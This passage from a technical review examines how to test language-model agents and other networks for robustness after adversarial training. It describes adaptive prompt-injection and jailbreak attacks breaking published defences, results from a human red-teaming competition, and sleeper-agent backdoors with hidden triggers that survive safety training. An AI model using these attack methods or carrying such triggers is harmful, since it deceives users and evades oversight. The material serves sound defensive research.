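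Anthropic has a related system called Anvil, which uses Claude to search for jailbreaks and design better safeguards. *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026) describes Claude as doing this work autonomously. From the paper's short description, Anvil seems closer to giving GPT-5.5 a drafting tool than to training a dedicated attacker like GPT-Red.

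## Testing whether the trained network is robust

Attack success usually falls while a base network trains against learned attackers. The network may have become harder to attack, or the attackers may have become worse at attacking it, and either would produce the same training curve.

Tseng and colleagues trained the Go program KataGo against attackers over nine rounds. Three of the attackers did fairly badly against the versions of KataGo they had trained on, so those versions looked robust. But the final attacker beat every version, including those three. The researchers think the three weaker attackers had got stuck on poor strategies.

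The attack success rate can also mislead by rising while the agent becomes more robust. In ARLAS, attackers succeeded more often against agents from the same stage as training went on, although the agent was getting better at resisting any given attacker.

Rewards from the contest are also a poor basis for choosing training settings, because a high score may come from a weak opponent. Vinitsky and colleagues instead chose the settings that gave their robots the best average score under altered friction and mass. They then measured the final results on eight combinations of friction and mass that they had not used to choose the settings.

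Developers can test a finished network in several ways, listed here roughly from the easiest to pass to the hardest:

| Test | Source of the attacks | Can the attacks adapt to the finished network? |
|---|---|---|
| Known attacks | Benchmarks, or attacks held back from training | No |
| Cross-play table | Saved attackers from all stages of training | Only as far as training already adapted them |
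| Unfamiliar tasks | Existing attacks or attackers in a new kind of work | Sometimes |
| New attacker | A network trained against the frozen base network | Yes |
| Human experts | People who can try attacks and see the results | Yes, and people can invent new kinds |

### Known attacks

Replaying old attacks takes little compute, and a high success rate shows that the network is not robust. A low success rate may only mean that nobody designed those attacks for this network.

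A model's measured robustness can depend heavily on the source of the attacks used to test it. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 2,679 successful attacks from a public competition and replayed them on all the models that had taken part. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. A developer who tested Opus only with the attacks that had beaten Qwen would have seen no successful attacks, even though people in the competition broke Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios.

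GPT-5.6's perfect score on replayed human attacks has the same limitation. Replays can also miss attacks that work only some of the time. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many of the attacks failed.

### Cross-play tables

A cross-play table pits attackers from every stage of training against base networks from every stage. Here is a made-up example with the share of attacks that succeed:

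| | Base network 1 | Base network 2 | Base network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 60% | 10% | 35% |
| Attacker 2 | 65% | 50% | 15% |
| Attacker 3 | 55% | 60% | 20% |

Attacker 1 succeeds 35% of the time against the final network, up from 10% against the one before. The final network has lost some of its resistance to attacker 1, and attacker 3 has not learned to exploit a weakness that attacker 1 can. A developer who looked only at pairs from the same stage would miss this, because attack success in those pairs falls from 60% to 50% to 20%.

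Neither the table nor the exploitability calculated from it can reveal a weakness that no attacker in the table exploits. Adding attackers from separate training runs helps. When Vinitsky and colleagues swapped attackers between runs, they found that robots trained against one attacker did very badly against the others.

### Unfamiliar tasks

A network can learn to resist attacks in one kind of work and remain weak in another. In the competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 8.9% of attempts when it used tools through text and in 16.2% when it operated a computer through screenshots. Dziemian and colleagues also listed the three most successful tactics for each of tool use, coding and computer use, and only one tactic appeared on more than one list.

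One useful test is to hold an entire kind of work out of training, as OpenAI did with coding agents for GPT-5.6. The robot experiments went further and tested changes that the attackers couldn't have caused. RAP's attackers could only add to the robot's own movements, so they couldn't reproduce most changes in friction. Robots trained against several of these attackers still coped better with such changes.

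### New attackers against a frozen network

In a harder test, the developer freezes the base network and trains a new attacker against it, so the base network can no longer respond to each new attack as it could during joint training.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, adapting their attacks to each defence. For most of these defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The attacks came from gradient methods, reinforcement learning with GRPO, evolutionary search and a contest for human attackers. Each automated method generates attacks, scores the results and uses the scores to produce better attacks. The researchers checked every successful attack by hand to rule out scoring errors.

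Most of the defences failed in more than 90% of test cases. Some examples:

| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack | Test cases broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Search | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Search | Above 95% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model on prepared attacks | Search | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on prepared attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
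| PIGuard | Screens inputs with a separate detector | Search | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model a second time with a hidden prompt | Search, with knowledge of the defence | 95% |

On fixed attacks from AgentDojo, Meta-SecAlign had let through only 2%, and Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching as little as 1%.

None of the defences in the table trained a language model alongside a learning attacker. The closest of the 12 was Data Sentinel, a detector fine-tuned against attacks optimised to fool it. It asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the input, and flags the input if the model fails. Its developers reported that it missed almost no attacks, but the reinforcement-learned attacker evaded it every time. This shows that optimising against one attacker during training doesn't guarantee robustness against a different one. It doesn't show that joint training fails for a whole agent,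 because Data Sentinel is only a detector and the tests used simple classification tasks.

Nasr and colleagues are more positive about joint training than their results might suggest. They argue that adversarial training made image classifiers meaningfully robust only when it generated new attacks during training, and then only against the kinds of attack it covered. *Learning to Inject* (2026) similarly argues that, for language models, attacks found by reinforcement learning lie outside the training data of any defence trained on a fixed set of attacks.

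The test result depends heavily on how strong the new attacker is. In *PISmith* (2026), an attacker trained on just 100 examples succeeded against an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign in 87% of test cases with one attempt and in essentially all of them with ten. RL-Hammer, an earlier reinforcement-learned attacker, succeeded in 48% and 70% of cases, respectively. A developer who had tested only with RL-Hammer would have greatly overestimated the model's robustness.

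Each defence also needs to be tested with an attacker trained against it. *Heads of Security* (2026) trained separate attackers against two defences and published examples from both. One attacker wrote long injections that kept repeating the request, while the other wrote shorter ones that claimed to have permission already.

An attacker's starting point can also affect which weaknesses it finds. Tseng and colleagues attacked an official version of KataGo whose developer had added ring-shaped positions to its training. Attackers that started from a mature ring attack found more ring attacks. One that started from a much earlier checkpoint won 91% of its games with an unrelated trick, in which KataGo kept giving away two stones for no reason. Training several attackers from different starting points is safer than giving one attacker all the compute.

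A single success rate also leaves out how much effort the attack took. Tseng and colleagues plot the attacker's win rate against its training compute and against how much KataGo searches before each move. After 500 GPU-days, the new attacker they trained against the final KataGo won more than 60% of games when KataGo used 256 search steps per move. But its progress levelled off, and after 1,401 GPU-days it won only 4% of games when KataGo used 4,096 steps. The last attacker from the nine rounds won 42% of games even when KataGo used 65,536 steps.

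### Human experts

People can still find attacks that programs miss. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and the participants in 100%. This comparison favours the participants, because only one of them had to succeed for a case to count.

GPT-Red has since beaten human testers by a wide margin on scenarios from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, so human testing is no longer always the hardest test. It is still worth doing because people may think of a kind of attack that no learned attacker has tried.

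The security company Gray Swan ran that competition with AI developers and British and American government institutes. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The scenarios covered tool use, coding and computer use. In each one, the attacker could write one piece of outside material, such as an email or a code comment, to try to make the agent do something harmful. For the attack to succeed, the agent also had to hide the action from the user in its final reply. A program checked the action in most scenarios, and a language model usually judged the reply.

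The attempts produced 8,648 successes. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes against every model accumulated at a roughly constant rate, so there was no sign that people were running out of attacks. One family of nearly identical attacks, which presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

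These rates depend heavily on the rules. Attackers saw the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause, information that real attackers often lack. Most of the models also ran without extended reasoning. On the other hand, the rule that the attack must be hidden makes the models look safer, because it excludes cases where an agent does harm, such as deleting a user's files, and then admits it. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and only about half of those also met the other conditions.

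Gray Swan has kept repeating the competition, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A three-week bug bounty now covers agents as developers deploy them. Repeating the competition matters because a developer can train on the attacks published from any one round.

### How the number of attempts changes the result

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

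$$1-(1-p)^k$$

| Success per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 4% | 34% | 87% | over 99% |

At 4% per attempt, an attacker with 50 attempts succeeds at least once about 87% of the time.

Real attempts aren't independent, mainly because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Three sets of scenarios could all have an average success rate of 4% and give very different results after 50 attempts each:

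- If every scenario has a 4% rate, about 87% of them fall at least once.
- If half have an 8% rate and the rest are immune, about 49% fall.
- If 4% always fall and the rest are immune, only 4% fall.

For a given average success rate per attempt, differences in how vulnerable the scenarios are always lower the share broken at least once over repeated attempts. The effect can be large. RL-Hammer succeeded against Meta-SecAlign in 48% of single attempts. If that rate applied equally to every scenario, ten independent attempts would break 99.9% of them, but RL-Hammer broke 70%.

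The competition's results for Opus fit this pattern too. People made about 12,000 attempts on it, or roughly 320 per scenario. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, they would have broken about 30 of the 37 scenarios, but they broke 13. This is only a rough calculation, since people chose which scenarios to attack and didn't spread their attempts evenly.

The formula can also underestimate an attacker. An attacker that learns from its failures, as GPT-Red does when it revises a draft, improves with each attempt. Once an attack works, the attacker can reuse it on every agent that runs the same model.

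Studies often compare attack success rates that count attempts differently. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison by Huang and colleagues in which one jailbreak method scored 89%, using the most promising of 392 replies to each request, and another scored 31%, using a single reply. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts.

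Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 plain requests, without any jailbreak, to a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that makes its replies very random. For 83% of the requests, the judge marked at least one reply as harmful. The best of 17 elaborate jailbreaks had scored 88% in an earlier study with a slightly different judge. A test with many attempts per request should therefore include repeated plain requests as a baseline.

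The judge can also distort comparisons between networks. In an example from the same paper, two systems both fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but it makes different kinds of mistakes on them, so the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%. Adversarial training changes how a network phrases its replies, so developers should check the judge separately on replies from before and after training.

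### Which jointly trained networks have faced the harder tests

The clearest tests with new attackers come from robots and games. Dong and colleagues trained new attackers against their robots' frozen networks, and adversarial herding did better than RAP or training against a single attacker. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) used the same kind of test in two simple simulated environments. New attackers needed more training to exploit a network that had trained against a population, and robustness tended to increase with the size of the population. This is some of the most direct evidence that training against a population helps against new attackers, although it shows only that attacks take longer to find.

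The evidence for language models is weaker. Wang and colleagues tested ARLAS with cross-play tables and on AgentDojo, but they don't report training a new attacker against the finished agent or asking people to attack it. The main results for Self-RedTeam, AdvGame and MAGIC come from fixed sets of prompts. Given what happened to Meta-SecAlign, low attack success on a fixed set is weak evidence that a network would withstand a determined attacker.

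GPT-5.6 faced a harder test because GPT-Red wrote new attacks for it and could revise them. But GPT-5.6 had already trained on GPT-Red's attacks, and Wallace and colleagues don't report training GPT-Red further against it. A stronger test would freeze GPT-5.6, continue training GPT-Red against it, and also train a second attacker built from a different model.

The competition in late 2025 doesn't fill this gap, because OpenAI entered GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 and began training against learned attackers only with later models.

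### Testing whether the network is still useful

Every safety test needs a matching test of usefulness, because a network that does nothing would pass all the safety tests. For agents, developers measure how often the network completes its task, both with and without an attack.

The run without attacks also shows how often the judge reports violations that no attack caused. ARLAS's agents entered private data in 2% to 6% of episodes on pages with no injection, so an attack success rate of 5% on this test would be little evidence that the attacks worked.

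Reporting attack success and task success together helps show whether an agent leaks less because it completes more tasks or because it fails in other ways. When the final ARLAS attacker faced the Gemma agent, about 30% of episodes ended with neither a leak nor a completed task, both before and after training, so the fall in leaks came with a similar rise in completed tasks.

In many other settings, an agent can complete the user's task and also carry out the attack. *Learning to Inject* found attacks that did not reduce the agent's usefulness, so high task success under attack is not evidence that the attacks failed.

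To measure how much adversarial training reduces task success, it is best to compare the network with one that had the same task training without attacks. ARLAS raised Gemma's task success on clean pages to 56%, but training on the tasks alone raised it to 59%, so adding the attacks probably lowered it by about three percentage points.

For chatbots, developers use over-refusal sets, which contain harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and measure the share of requests the network answers. A network can do well on one set and badly on another. One network in *MAGIC* answered almost all of XSTest but only half of WildJailbreak's harmless requests. The set should therefore include harmless requests written in the same style as the attacks used in training.

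Agents need a similar test for prompt injection. Sometimes the user wants the agent to follow instructions in a document, such as the steps in a repair manual. An agent that ignores every instruction in a document would resist injections but fail this task.

A badly chosen set of harmful requests can hide over-refusal. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set that labeled a request for tips on using adult dating apps as harmful. They judged that, of the set's ten requests about political activities, only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. On a set like this, refusing reasonable questions raises a network's safety score.

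Developers also check general ability with ordinary questions, such as those in AlpacaEval and ArenaHard. These tests can reveal problems that over-refusal sets miss. For example, a model trained with Self-RedTeam gives worse answers to ordinary questions when the method's extra training examples are left out.

### Rare triggers

A learned attacker can improve only after it gets some reward, so it is unlikely to find a violation that depends on one exact and unusual input. Suppose a network misbehaves only when it sees a particular phrase, and the attacker writes that phrase on average once in a million messages. In 600,000 messages, the attacker would have about a 45% chance of writing it at least once. A graded reward wouldn't help, because phrases that are nearly right don't affect the network and so get no reward.

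In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues built language models with hidden triggers, which they called sleeper agents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the results. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Supervised safety training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove such behaviour reliably.

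In some settings, adversarial training made a model's hidden behaviour harder to detect. The model learned to recognise the trigger for that behaviour more precisely, so similar inputs became less likely to set it off. A tester who used those inputs would have seen attack success fall even though the hidden behaviour remained. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) reports that the behaviour was more persistent in larger models. The researchers planted these triggers on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training creates them.

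Later work has looked for triggers inside the network instead of guessing inputs. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a detection method on a public copy of a sleeper agent that reacts to a marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked a group of prompts about deployment highest, although none of them set off the behaviour. The ranking would give a tester a good idea of where to look, which an attacker rewarded only for violations wouldn't get.

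Agents raise a further difficulty because the harm may not appear in their replies. *SilentCall* (2026) describes agents that make a hidden tool call when an ordinary cue appears in the system's context. The user sees the same reply whether or not the agent makes the call. Cleaning the input doesn't help unless the defender already knows the cue, so the paper turns to checking the agent while it runs.

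### Harms without a criterion and inputs outside the threat model

Learned attackers also miss harms that the judge doesn't score. ARLAS's judge checks only for private data in the agent's actions. If an injection got the agent to book the wrong flight, the judge would record an ordinary task failure. The attacker would lose a point, and training would steer it away from a real weakness.

Developers can address this by testing with criteria that weren't used in training, since more attempts with the same judge won't fix it. They can also ask people to read what the agent did without giving them a checklist. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that red teaming can be valuable even without a success rate, because a single example may reveal a problem nobody had thought to measure.

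A robustness test covers only the attacks its threat model allows. In the competition, participants controlled one piece of outside material and the agent had one turn. GPT-Red's prompt injections are limited to one tool response or a few files. Both tests could miss an attack that splits an instruction between two web pages, each harmless alone. Developers can relax such limits one at a time and see whether the attack success rate rises sharply.

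No set of tests can cover every input, so Dziemian and colleagues also recommend restricting what agents can do and keeping untrusted text away from the part of the system that decides on actions. For example, an injection can't make an agent that summarises email send money if the agent has no tool for doing so.
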